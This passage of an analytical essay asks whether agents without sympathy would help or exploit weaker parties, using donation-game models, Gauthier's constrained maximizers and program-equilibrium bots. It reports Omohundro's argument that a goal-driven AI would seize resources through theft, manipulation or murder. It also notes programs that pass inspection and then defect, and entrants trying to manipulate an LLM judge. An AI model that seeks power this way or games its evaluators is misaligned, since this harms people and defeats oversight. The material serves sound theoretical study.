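An agent without evolved motives also lacks sympathy. Omohundro (2008) argues that even a robot built only to play chess would try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety", unless its designers took special care. The robot wouldn't need a taste for power to do this, because more money would let it buy chess books and hire tutors, and more computers would let it search for better moves. Almost any other goal would give it similar reasons to want more resources. One of Yudkowsky's readers likewise pointed out that wanting power over other people needs an evolutionary explanation, but wanting the power to accomplish one's goals doesn't.

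If somebody else already has the resources, the robot could get them in several ways. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. The robot would choose among these only by how well each helps its chess. It would probably trade with someone who could defend their property, and might steal from someone who couldn't.

Omohundro compares the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. He gives estimates that sociopaths are 4% of the population and 20% of prisoners, and notes that laws usually keep them from doing harm. He therefore recommends both building machines with cooperative goals and setting up laws to restrain them. He thinks the laws might even change a machine's goals. Agents normally resist such changes, because an agent that wants something else will do less for its present goal, but a criminal machine might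 agree to add respect for the law to its goals if that kept it out of prison. Others would need a lot of power over the machine to make it accept this.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that training an AI to behave kindly would make it kind in the way humans are. Kindness helped our ancestors partly by winning them allies, but an agent can win allies in other ways, for instance by being known for honesty or by making its thinking easy for others to inspect. Human kindness also has many details that could have been different, such as how long people stay patient and which kinds of cheating they mind. In another sort of mind, these details might be so different that we wouldn't call the result kindness.

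Soares also suspects that people feel each other's pain partly because the brain uses the same machinery to understand others as it uses to understand itself. An AI might have no such overlap. Even if it acquired some kindness, it might later abandon it on reflection. If it noticed that it was kind only to people it could see, it might extend that kindness to everyone else, or it might conclude that being kind was a mistake.

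The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised a similar question about humans: whether their prosocial values look as they do, and stay stable through a person's life, only because people evolved and live among many others with roughly equal power. One participant in that discussion took the saying that power corrupts as a sign that human social instincts hold up poorly as people become more capable. A reader of Yudkowsky's first essay on power had gone further, arguing that morality is a way of settling conflicts between parties of about equal strength, and that a party strong enough to push the others aside can do without it, whatever its psychology. This is close to Hume's argument about the weak creatures, except that Hume expected compassion to protect them.

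Carlsmith's suggestion is hard to test on people because nobody has ever been strong enough to ignore everyone else for good. Many participants in dictator games share money with strangers who can't retaliate, but their power over the strangers lasts a few minutes and involves a few dollars, and then they go back to living among equals.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is more hopeful than Soares that AIs would have at least a little kindness. He means a willingness to make a trivial effort, not large sacrifices, to help weak creatures get what they want. Humans do this to some extent, and he thinks they would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on whatever weak creatures happened to exist. Humans also kill cows when that is useful, but not for arbitrarily small benefits.

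Christiano argues that selection against such a small amount of kindness would be negligible, so a mind with many messy preferences could easily have some. Developers also train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the AIs for seeming kind. He thinks the opposing arguments might lower the chance of slight kindness to about half, or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero. He accepts, though, that kindness would eventually disappear if training went on long enough in situations where it was a serious handicap.

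Soares replied that there are many ways to care slightly about what weak creatures want, and most wouldn't be good for them. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes literally, so only the most careful wishers would survive. He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks that if we met a young alien species, we would rather teach it about friendship than give it whatever it wanted.

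Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI, responded more directly to the objection that many values recommend being nice to parties of similar strength, but far fewer recommend it to an agent much stronger than everyone else. He imagined the kindest and wisest person you know becoming far more powerful than anyone else and losing any evolved drive to exploit power. He finds it plausible that this person would stay kind. An agent that learned to care about others while it was their equal might therefore keep caring after it became more powerful than them. He hopes that people could build such an AI, but he has no strong reason to think training would produce one automatically.

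Sotala's imaginary person has lost only the harmful motives and still has the kind ones, which a blank-slate agent never had. Neither Sotala nor Christiano claims that an agent with no concern for others would have a reason to help someone powerless. They disagree with the pessimists about whether the AIs people build will lack that concern.

### Two goals, with and without power

The donation game can separate the effect of an agent's goal from the effect of the other party's power. As before, helping takes 1 unit from the agent and gives the other party 3. One agent is indifferent to the other's gains and losses, while a second agent counts them at 0.4 of its own. A party with power returns the help with probability 0.9. A party without power can't return it, and nobody else will reward or punish the agent on that party's behalf. The table gives the agent's average gain from helping once,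 measured by its own goal:

| Agent's goal | Party with power | Party without power |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the other's good | 1.7 | −1 |
| Counts the other's good at 0.4 | 2.54 | 0.2 |

The indifferent agent helps only if it expects more than 1 unit back, so the chance of a return must be above one third. The caring agent's weight is above one third, the threshold given earlier for helping without any return, so it helps both parties and its cooperation isn't conditional on power.

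A weaker concern may not be enough to make an agent help someone who can't repay it. An agent that counts the other's good at 0.2 of its own loses 0.4 by helping. Its concern still matters with other partners, because it will help anyone who has more than a one in seven chance of returning the favour.

The agents also differ in what they would take. Suppose each agent could take its neighbour's ladder, gaining 1 unit while the neighbour lost 3. The indifferent agent takes it if nobody will punish the theft. The caring agent leaves the ladder alone because taking it would make the agent 0.2 worse off by its own goal. The dividing line is again a weight of one third on the neighbour's loss.

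If the ladder is of no use to either agent, neither has a reason to take it, though a person who enjoyed dominating others might take it anyway. Yudkowsky's argument is reassuring about theft for the pleasure of domination, but Omohundro is worried about the theft of useful ladders. Laws can protect useful ladders too. A 60% chance of a 2-unit fine means an average loss of 1.2 units for the thief, which is enough to deter the indifferent agent. The neighbour then has some power after all, because other people will act on the neighbour's behalf.

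In the model by Colnaghi and colleagues, the strong party becomes stronger as α rises. This gives it less reason to cooperate if it is indifferent to the weak party, but more reason if it values the weak party's good, because its help is worth more. When α is 0.65, that help is worth 4.95 units to the weak party, so a strong agent that values the weak party's good at just over 0.2 times its own would help even if it got nothing in return.

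An agent with the very small kindness that Christiano describes might value another's good at one millionth of its own. It would then help for nothing in return only when the benefit to the other was more than a million times its own loss. This might happen fairly often if the agent had so much that losing a little made almost no difference to its goal. However, the same agent would take the ladder whenever it had a real use for it, much as humans use cows.

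### Refusing to help as an incentive

The caring agent in the table gains 0.2 by helping someone who gives nothing back, even if that person could help but refuses. If the two meet repeatedly, the agent may still have reason to withhold help, because doing so can change what the other does.

In the repeated game with a continuation probability of 0.9, suppose a self-interested partner knows the agent's rule and responds to it. As before, if the agent always helps, the partner exploits it and gets 30 while the agent loses 10. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, each gets 20. The caring agent therefore values always helping at −10 + 0.4 × 30 = 2 and tit-for-tat at 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 28.

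Refusing to help defectors is worthwhile here even though the agent cares about them. An agent that valued its partner's good as much as its own would also prefer tit-for-tat, because the two get a total of 40 when both cooperate and only 20 when one always defects.

The caring agent does lose something by playing tit-for-tat if the partner will always defect. Always helping such a partner is worth 2 to the agent, while tit-for-tat is worth only the 0.2 from the first round. If the partner might instead be responsive, tit-for-tat is still the better rule as long as the chance of that is above about 6.5%.

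A stubborn partner might exploit this. Each refusal loses the agent 0.2, which is worth it if there is even a 1% chance that the refusal will lead to lasting cooperation. But after enough failed attempts, the agent may give up on changing the partner and go back to helping. A partner who expects this has a reason to hold out. The indifferent agent doesn't have this problem, because it always loses by helping someone who gives nothing back. The caring agent could perhaps protect itself as Shulman suggested, by giving itself a desire not to help defectors and letting others know.

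None of this gives the caring agent a reason to refuse the neighbour who is leaving tomorrow. That neighbour won't have another chance to cooperate, so the agent would lose 0.2 and gain nothing by refusing, unless other people would hear about the refusal and change their behaviour. The same is true of someone too ill or too poor to help anyone. The agent should therefore make its help conditional on people's conduct where it can influence that conduct, but not on their power.

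The agent then has to tell people who can't help from people who won't, and some will have a reason to deceive it. A self-interested partner who successfully pretends to be helpless gets 3 units a round, compared with 2 for cooperating. If the agent sees through the pretence and switches to tit-for-tat, the relationship is worth 28 units to it instead of 2. So if one in twenty apparently helpless partners were pretending, it would be worth giving up as much as 1.3 units per partner to find out which ones.

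## Agents whose disposition can be detected

An agent can have a reason to cooperate even in a single meeting if its partner can tell what kind of agent it is. Suppose the departing neighbour needs the pump today and has a ladder that the agent needs today, and each must decide before seeing what the other does. This is the one-shot donation game, in which defecting leaves the agent 1 unit better off than cooperating, whatever the neighbour does. But suppose the neighbour can tell in advance whether the agent keeps such bargains, and lends the ladder only if it does. An agent that keeps them then gets 2 units, compared with 0 for one that doesn't.

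### Straightforward and constrained maximizers

In *Morals by agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to build a theory of morality on this kind of advantage. Economists usually identify rationality with maximising one's own utility, which seems to leave no room for moral rules that limit the pursuit of self-interest. Gauthier's answer begins with situations like the donation game, where everyone does worse if each person maximises directly.

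He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always picks the act that serves it best given what the others do, so it defects in every one-shot dilemma. A constrained maximizer keeps to a joint plan that benefits it if it expects the others to do so too, and otherwise defects. It has no reason to help the neighbour who has no ladder, or Hume's weak creatures, because no bargain with them would leave it better off.

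If everyone could read everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would cooperate with one another and exclude straightforward maximizers. Straightforward maximizers would do better if nobody could read dispositions. Gauthier thought people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

He worked out how good this judgement has to be. In his example, a player gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 if neither cooperates and 0 for being exploited. Constrained maximizers make up a share *r* of the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one meets a straightforward maximizer, it fails to see what it is facing and gets exploited with probability *q*. In all other cases neither cooperates. The average payoffs are:

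Constrained maximizer: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

Straightforward maximizer: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

Both start from the 1/3 that anyone can get without cooperation. The constrained maximizer adds 1/3 whenever it finds a partner of its own kind and loses 1/3 whenever someone fools it. The straightforward maximizer adds 2/3 whenever it fools someone. The first payoff is higher when *rp* exceeds (1 + *r*)*q*, so constrained maximization is the better disposition when

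*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, *p* must be more than three times *q*. The same steps with the donation game payoffs used so far (3, 2, 0 and −1) give a lower threshold for *p*/*q*, 1 + 1/(2*r*), because being exploited is a smaller loss there relative to the gain from mutual cooperation.

| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*q* must exceed (Gauthier's payoffs) | *p*/*q* must exceed (donation game) |
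|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 6 |
| 25% | 5 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Constrained maximizers therefore have trouble becoming established when they are rare. With *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.2, they do better than straightforward maximizers in Gauthier's example only when they make up more than half the population. A handful of them among straightforward maximizers would need to be almost impossible to fool. Straightforward maximizers also have a strong incentive to imitate them, which raises *q*, so constrained maximizers must be good at detecting others' dispositions.

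A blank-slate agent doesn't have to belong to a population to use the formula. It can treat *r*, *p* and *q* as beliefs about the partners it will meet, and it needs no sympathy for them. But those partners must be able to detect its disposition, and an agent that never blushes or hesitates may be harder to read than a human.

### The moment of acting

Suppose the neighbour has judged the agent correctly and left the ladder by the gate. The agent would then be 1 unit better off keeping its pump. If it considers only the effects of its next act, it has no reason to hand the pump over, since the neighbour can't reverse its judgement.

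Gauthier replied that an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition, and that a disposition is rational if having it serves the agent at least as well as having any other would. Lending the pump expresses the disposition that got the agent the ladder, so on this view it's rational even though the agent would do better by keeping the pump.

Many philosophers accept the first half of this and reject the second. It can be rational to make oneself irrational. Derek Parfit gives the example of a man facing a robber who takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that hardly makes his mad actions afterwards rational.

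The principle also has an awkward consequence for threats. In the last section, an agent gave itself a desire for revenge to deter attackers. If that was the best disposition to have, Gauthier's principle implies that retaliating is rational even after the threat has failed and retaliation will only make things worse. In the 1980s he accepted this about nuclear retaliation. By 1994 he had narrowed the principle so that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Lending the pump passes this test because the agent gets 2 instead of 0, but taking revenge after a failed threat fails it because the agent loses 6 units instead of 5.

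A blank-slate agent can avoid much of this dispute if it can change its own decision rule. Before the change, even an agent that counts only the effects of its choices has a reason to become a constrained maximizer, provided that others will notice. After that, the change only has to last. If the agent could drop its new disposition as soon as the ladder arrived, a good enough judge would have noticed that too and not handed over the ladder.

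### Reciprocal cooperators

The philosopher Peter Danielson accepted that a rational agent might constrain itself, but in the early 1990s he objected that Gauthier's agents constrain themselves too much. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate, including people who would cooperate even if it defected. It gains nothing by cooperating with those people rather than defecting. Danielson proposed a reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with those whose cooperation depends on its own.

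If everyone can read everyone else's disposition, the agent's payoffs in the donation game are:

| Agent | Other cooperates unconditionally | Other is a constrained maximizer | Other is a reciprocal cooperator | Other is a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Constrained maximizer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
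| Straightforward maximizer | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the constrained maximizer against each of these four, and better against unconditional cooperators, so constrained maximization is weakly dominated. The difference could also affect which dispositions spread in a population. Unconditional cooperators can spread by luck among constrained maximizers, as they did among tit-for-tat players, and once they exceed two thirds of the population, a straightforward maximizer can invade. Among reciprocal cooperators, unconditional cooperators lose 1 in most meetings and soon die out.

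Real reciprocators come in more than two kinds. Some economists have argued that people's willingness to help depends on how altruistic they think the other person is, and that many different preferences like this could survive natural selection. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, simulated competition among such preferences. He found that reciprocity was necessary but not sufficient for the best cooperation. In some simulated populations, preferences cycled endlessly, and in others, some cooperators exploited other cooperators.

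The table also does not show a difficulty that arises when two reciprocal cooperators meet. Each has to know whether the other's choice depends on its own, which depends on whether its own choice depends on the other's, and so on. Gauthier's constrained maximizers face a similar circularity. Showing that such a rule gives any answer requires a more exact account of what it means to read a disposition.

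### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs provide that account, because a program can act and can also be read by another program. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and outputs the player's move. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

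According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should both cooperate, since they will reason alike. Douglas Hofstadter later called this superrationality. The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that a player also has to cope with opponents who reason differently. Players who exchange source code have evidence of how their opponent reasons, so they don't have to assume that they reason alike.

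The simplest cooperative program, called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If a player replaced one of them with any other program, the remaining CliqueBot would defect and the player would get at most 0, so the pair is a program equilibrium of the one-shot game. Defection still strictly dominates cooperation as a move, but the players are choosing programs, and changing one program also changes the other side's move. The player also no longer faces the temptation at the gate, because it makes no further choice once the program is running.

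CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. If two programmers had the same idea but wrote it differently, their programs would defect against each other.

FairBot is meant to respond to what a program does rather than how it is written. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The search can use the ordinary axioms of arithmetic because statements about programs can be translated into statements about numbers. If FairBot finds a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. No opponent can exploit it as long as the axioms prove only true statements, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent will too.

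Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The result isn't obvious, because each FairBot is looking for a proof about the result of the other's search, and mutual defection seems just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb showed that arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for statements S that it can also prove.

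Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, each FairBot would learn from it that the other cooperates and would cooperate too, so S would be true. This implication follows from the FairBots' code and is provable in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, S itself is therefore provable in arithmetic, so both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. The argument doesn't depend on how the code is written, so FairBots in different programming languages also cooperate. A practical version has to limit the length of the proofs it searches, but the result still holds if the limit is large enough.

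A program called CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots both defect and get 0 each, even though their rule might seem friendlier than one that requires proof of cooperation. If there were a proof that both defect, both would find it and defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists, so they do defect.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of what happens when CupodBot meets FairBot, for one particular proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns FairBot into CupodBot, and turns any proof about one program into an equally long proof about the other. The two must therefore make opposite moves when they meet with the same limit on proof length. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot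 cooperates. FairBot gets 3 and CupodBot loses 1. Duclaux and colleagues also verified the argument with a proof-checking program.

### Copying by simulation

Searching for proofs is slow, so a program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the result. But two programs that do this will run each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's move against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates immediately, and every program above it copies that move. With ε at 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average.

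This is close to tit-for-tat, with simulations in place of rounds. The chance of a further simulation, 1 − ε, replaces the continuation probability *w* in the earlier condition *w* > *c*/*b*, so ε can be as high as two thirds here, the same limit as for forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat. The threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation between repeated partners can therefore also sustain it between strangers who meet once, if each can simulate the other.

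The random element lets an unconditional defector sometimes exploit Oesterheld's program. With ε at 0.05, the program loses an average of 0.05 per meeting.

Several programs that take different approaches to cooperation also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that FairBot and the simulating program do. Both also cooperate with a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's, which is easier than proving outright that the opponent will cooperate. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of these programs.

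Simulation works less well with more than two players. If each of three players simulates the other two with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε at 0.1, that is 1.8, so there are more than 350 simulations on average at the tenth level, and the process may never end. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) present programs that do much better, especially if all the players can see the same random numbers. They prove a folk theorem for their programs when the players share these numbers. They also show that without them, simulation can't produce every outcome that Tennenholtz's code-matching programs can.

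As in repeated games, there are so many equilibria that an agent can't determine which program to submit just from being able to read code. Two unconditional defectors are also in equilibrium, since a player facing one gets the same payoff from submitting FairBot as from defecting unconditionally. Because FairBot does no worse there, an agent that can verify before it acts doesn't need as much confidence in its partner as it would to open with tit-for-tat.

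### Partial transparency

Few agents can see each other's full workings. Some can read code reasonably well without proving theorems about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best language models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about game-playing programs. Usually, though, an agent has only clues to another's disposition, which is the problem Gauthier addressed.

Duclaux and colleagues had eight programs play the donation game with the payoffs used here, and gave them clues of varying quality about which program they were facing. Each program receives a probability for each of the eight possible opponents. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with if it were certain of their identity, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed threshold, called its caution. Transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that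 the clues remove.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8 and clues based on the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, cooperation appeared at a transparency of 0.14 when the clues came from behaviour and 0.07 when they came from similarities in the code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

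In Gauthier's terms, more caution lowers *q*, because fewer defectors pass as cooperators, but it also lowers *p*, because more cooperators fail to recognise each other. The simulations suggest that moderately trusting agents can cooperate with fairly poor information. The exact thresholds shouldn't be taken too seriously, since they come from a small set of programs the researchers chose.

What an agent observes about another program matters more than how good the observations are. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only outcomes that are stable without randomising are those of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection. For example, an agent might watch how a program behaves with a hundred sample opponents. If the program can recognise the samples, it can behave perfectly with all of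 them and defect in the real game. The agent's observations then give it no reason to cooperate, however detailed they are.

### Whether to exploit an unconditional cooperator

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever its opponent's code, because it can easily prove from CooperateBot's code that CooperateBot will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues regard this as FairBot's main fault, because FairBot gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Danielson raised the same objection, and PrudentBot, the remedy Barasz and colleagues propose, resembles his reciprocal cooperator.

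PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. FairBot meets both conditions, and CooperateBot fails the second. The test has to involve a third program because FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with PrudentBot and differ only in how they treat other programs. Barasz and colleagues prove that no program of this general type can tell the two apart by looking only at how an opponent treats the program itself.

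The second proof also needs a stronger assumption than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it fails to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if the axioms of arithmetic contradicted each other, they would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot therefore has to assume that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove about itself.

The table below gives each program's move against CooperateBot and its average payoffs, with ε at 0.05 for Oesterheld's program.

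| Program | Move against CooperateBot | Payoff against CooperateBot | Payoff against DefectBot | Payoff against FairBot | Payoff against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | Defects | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | Defects | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| FairBot | Cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Oesterheld's program | Cooperates | 2 | −0.05 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | Defects | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

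PrudentBot does at least as well as any other program in every column. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Oesterheld discusses how programs that simulate their opponents could avoid cooperating with CooperateBot.

Many people will feel that FairBot behaves better. Barasz and colleagues think this feeling comes from imagining CooperateBot as a trusting person, and they offer a deliberately silly example to weaken it. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate into something that puts you in hospital, with a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, you are in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that cooperates unconditionally, but nobody thinks you should repay it by spreading the cold. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post about the same work, makes the same point using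 the example of rocks that happen not to fall on you.

The example works partly because nobody cares about viruses. According to the post, some things that can't adjust their behaviour to yours may still have interests you care about, in which case the game may no longer be a true prisoner's dilemma. The agent from the last section that counts the other's good at 0.4 of its own gets 2.8 by cooperating with an unconditional cooperator and 2.6 by exploiting it. It would not exploit the trusting person, for the same reason that it would help the neighbour who can't repay. An indifferent agent gets only 2 by cooperating and 3 by exploiting, so it does better to exploit.

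PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, despite its faultless conduct, because CooperateBot would cooperate with any partner. CooperateBot decides whether its partner receives 3 units, just as FairBot does, so the two have equal power in the sense used here. PrudentBot's rule therefore isn't quite cooperation conditional on power.

An indifferent agent might still have reason to spare CooperateBot if other agents can tell how it would treat CooperateBot. No program is best against every possible opponent, because for any program there could be another that punishes it for some feature of its code. Barasz and colleagues doubt that programs punishing such oddly particular features would arise naturally, but it is less odd to punish an agent for exploiting CooperateBot, just as people often judge a companion by how they treat a waiter. One of Duclaux and colleagues' eight programs, TitForTatBot, makes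 the move its opponent would make against CooperateBot, so it refuses to cooperate with any program that exploits unconditional cooperators.

Suppose a population consists of FairBots, a share *u* of CooperateBots and a share *g* of programs that judge others in this way. FairBot gets 2 from everyone. PrudentBot gets 1 more than FairBot from each CooperateBot but 2 less from each judging program, so it averages 2 + *u* − 2*g*. Exploiting CooperateBot is worthwhile only if CooperateBots are more than twice as common as the judging programs.

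However, another of the eight programs, OBot, cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against all the others, so it passes TitForTatBot's inspection and then exploits it. And a judge that is itself indifferent gains nothing in a single meeting by refusing to cooperate with PrudentBot, since it gets 0 when FairBot would have got 2.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of the eight programs with full transparency, letting those with higher payoffs spread. Every population ended in full cooperation. FairBot was sometimes the only survivor, but usually it lived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. Conditional cooperators can protect many unconditional ones. In a mixture of two thirds CooperateBots, two ninths TitForTatBots and one ninth FairBots, DefectBot gets 3 from two thirds of its meetings and nothing from the rest, so it averages 2, no more than everyone else gets.

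This is only a weak answer to Danielson, though it appears to favor unconditional cooperation. If Duclaux and colleagues' assumption about an unsolved question in logic is correct, none of the eight programs both exploits CooperateBot and reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot. PrudentBot, which does both, would average about 2.2 if added to that mixture and would begin to spread, and the CooperateBots would lose 1 each time they met it.

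The unsolved question also bears on how easily a real agent could follow PrudentBot's rule. PrudentBot has to prove that another program's search for a proof will fail, and nobody knows how long the shortest such proof is relative to the search itself. An agent with limited time may be able to establish that its partner will cooperate, but not why.

If the agent can't tell whether its partner cooperates unconditionally or conditionally, it should usually cooperate. Suppose it gives probability *m* to the partner being an unconditional cooperator, and the remaining probability to the partner being a FairBot that will detect a defection in advance and defect too. Cooperating gets 2 either way, while defecting gets 3*m* on average, so defecting is better only if *m* is above two thirds. A willingness to exploit also risks making the agent look like a straightforward maximizer. If half of all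 partners are conditional cooperators and one in twenty is unconditional, exploiting the unconditional ones gains the agent an average of 0.05 per meeting. It loses all of that gain if the conditional cooperators become five percentage points less likely to recognise it as a conditional cooperator.

A programmer could protect a CooperateBot by adding one line of code that makes it defect against exact copies of DefectBot. It would pass PrudentBot's second test, and PrudentBot would cooperate with it, although it would still cooperate with PrudentBot unconditionally.

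## A dictator who reads the recipient's strategy

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate because the other program also has a move, which depends on theirs. In the dictator game, the recipient has no move. Michael Glass designed a version in which the dictator first reads the recipient's written strategy, and he published a full account of his tournament, *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, in August 2026.

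He introduces the game with two species that meet in deep space. Civilisations that arose separately are unlikely to have reached spaceflight within a century of each other, so one of them will probably hold almost all the power. The stronger species may also be able to study the weaker one well enough to tell how it would have behaved with the roles reversed. He uses the game to ask whether a self-interested stronger party would have any use for that information.

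### Rules and payoffs

The dictator has 60 units and must either split them equally or keep them all. A player who receives *v* units gets a utility of ln(1 + *v*), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Thirty units are worth ln 31, or about 3.43, and sixty are worth ln 61, or about 4.11, which is only about a fifth more.

The dictator therefore loses 4.11 − 3.43 = 0.68 by sharing. The recipient gains 3.43, because receiving nothing is worth ln 1 = 0. The gain is about 5.07 times the loss, so a strategy that shares with five others still gains overall if doing so leads one more to share with it.

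Every strategy meets every other strategy, and a copy of itself, once as dictator and once as recipient. Over the two rounds, the agent's total payoff is:

| | Other shares as dictator | Other takes as dictator |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shares as dictator | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| Agent takes as dictator | 7.55 | 4.11 |

Subtracting 4.11 from each number gives the one-shot donation game again, with *c* = 0.68 and *b* = 3.43. The recipient has no power within a round, but the two players swap roles, so they are equals over the whole encounter. This makes the tournament more like the games between programs in the last section than its name suggests.

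### Nine strategies and a judge

The nine strategies total about five hundred words. The table below gives each strategy's rule, how many of the nine it shares with, how many share with it, and its score. Both counts include its own copy.

| Strategy | Shares with | Gives to | Gets from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Those who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation Coalition | Cooperators who don't share with selfish strategies | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
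| Chivalry | Those who would share with an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional Cooperator | Those with similar norms of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Those who seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Those whose copies would share with one another | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Those whose decisions depend on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
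| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

Some of these strategies are prose versions of earlier ones. Mirror follows FairBot's rule, and Chivalry follows TitForTatBot's. Cooperation Coalition resembles PrudentBot, since it is designed to share only when sharing is what gets it a share in return, but it also takes from anyone who is generous to selfish strategies.

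A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, acted as judge. For each of the 81 pairings, it read the rules and both texts, applied the dictator's strategy and answered "share" or "take". Two published transcripts show the kind of reasoning involved. They come from an earlier example tournament, in which the dictator could divide the 60 units in any way. In *Round 18*, the recipient addressed its readers as friends and promised always to split equally. The dictator, an earlier version of Conditional Cooperator, kept all 60 units because the judge reasoned that someone who shares with everybody isn't a *conditional* cooperator. In *Round 29*, that same version of Conditional Cooperator was the recipient, and the dictator, Anti-exploiter, had a text with instructions to look for a kind, cooperative or generous strategy. The judge found the recipient cooperative and split the money, even though the recipient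 would take everything from a friendly stranger.

Glass had two more models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judge the nine strategies again. They agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, and all the disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether Anti-exploiter is too generous to selfish strategies. This is good evidence that the texts are fairly clear, but weaker evidence that the judgements are correct, because models trained on much the same writing may share the same biases.

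They might lean the same way when two Mirrors meet, a case where it would be consistent for both to share or for both to take. Löb's theorem settled the same question for two FairBots, but nothing in Mirror's text settles it. The judge chose sharing, partly by comparing Mirror to tit-for-tat, and Glass defends this choice as what someone writing such a text would have meant. A population of Mirrors gets 6.87 per encounter if the judge chooses sharing and 4.11 if it chooses taking, so their success depends on the judge reading their text favorably.

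The judge also holds every party to its strategy text. When Glass announced the tournament in *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a commenter expected it to become a contest in writing texts that manipulate the judge. Glass replied that he reviewed entries by hand and rejected clear attempts. Outside the tournament, nobody guarantees that a party will do what its text says, and Duclaux and colleagues' result about programs suggests that without that guarantee, reading the text would give no reason to cooperate.

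### Why the unconditional strategies do badly

Selfish saves 0.68 every time it refuses to share, but only Generous shares with it. Generous shares with all nine strategies, but four of them take from it, including Cooperation Coalition, Conditional Cooperator and Intelligence, which treat unconditional sharing as a fault.

Selfish and Generous are both weakly dominated. Cooperation Coalition gets at least as much as Selfish against each of the nine strategies, and more against several. Mirror, Chivalry, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability each weakly dominate Generous. Only the top three strategies are not weakly dominated by any other in the pool.

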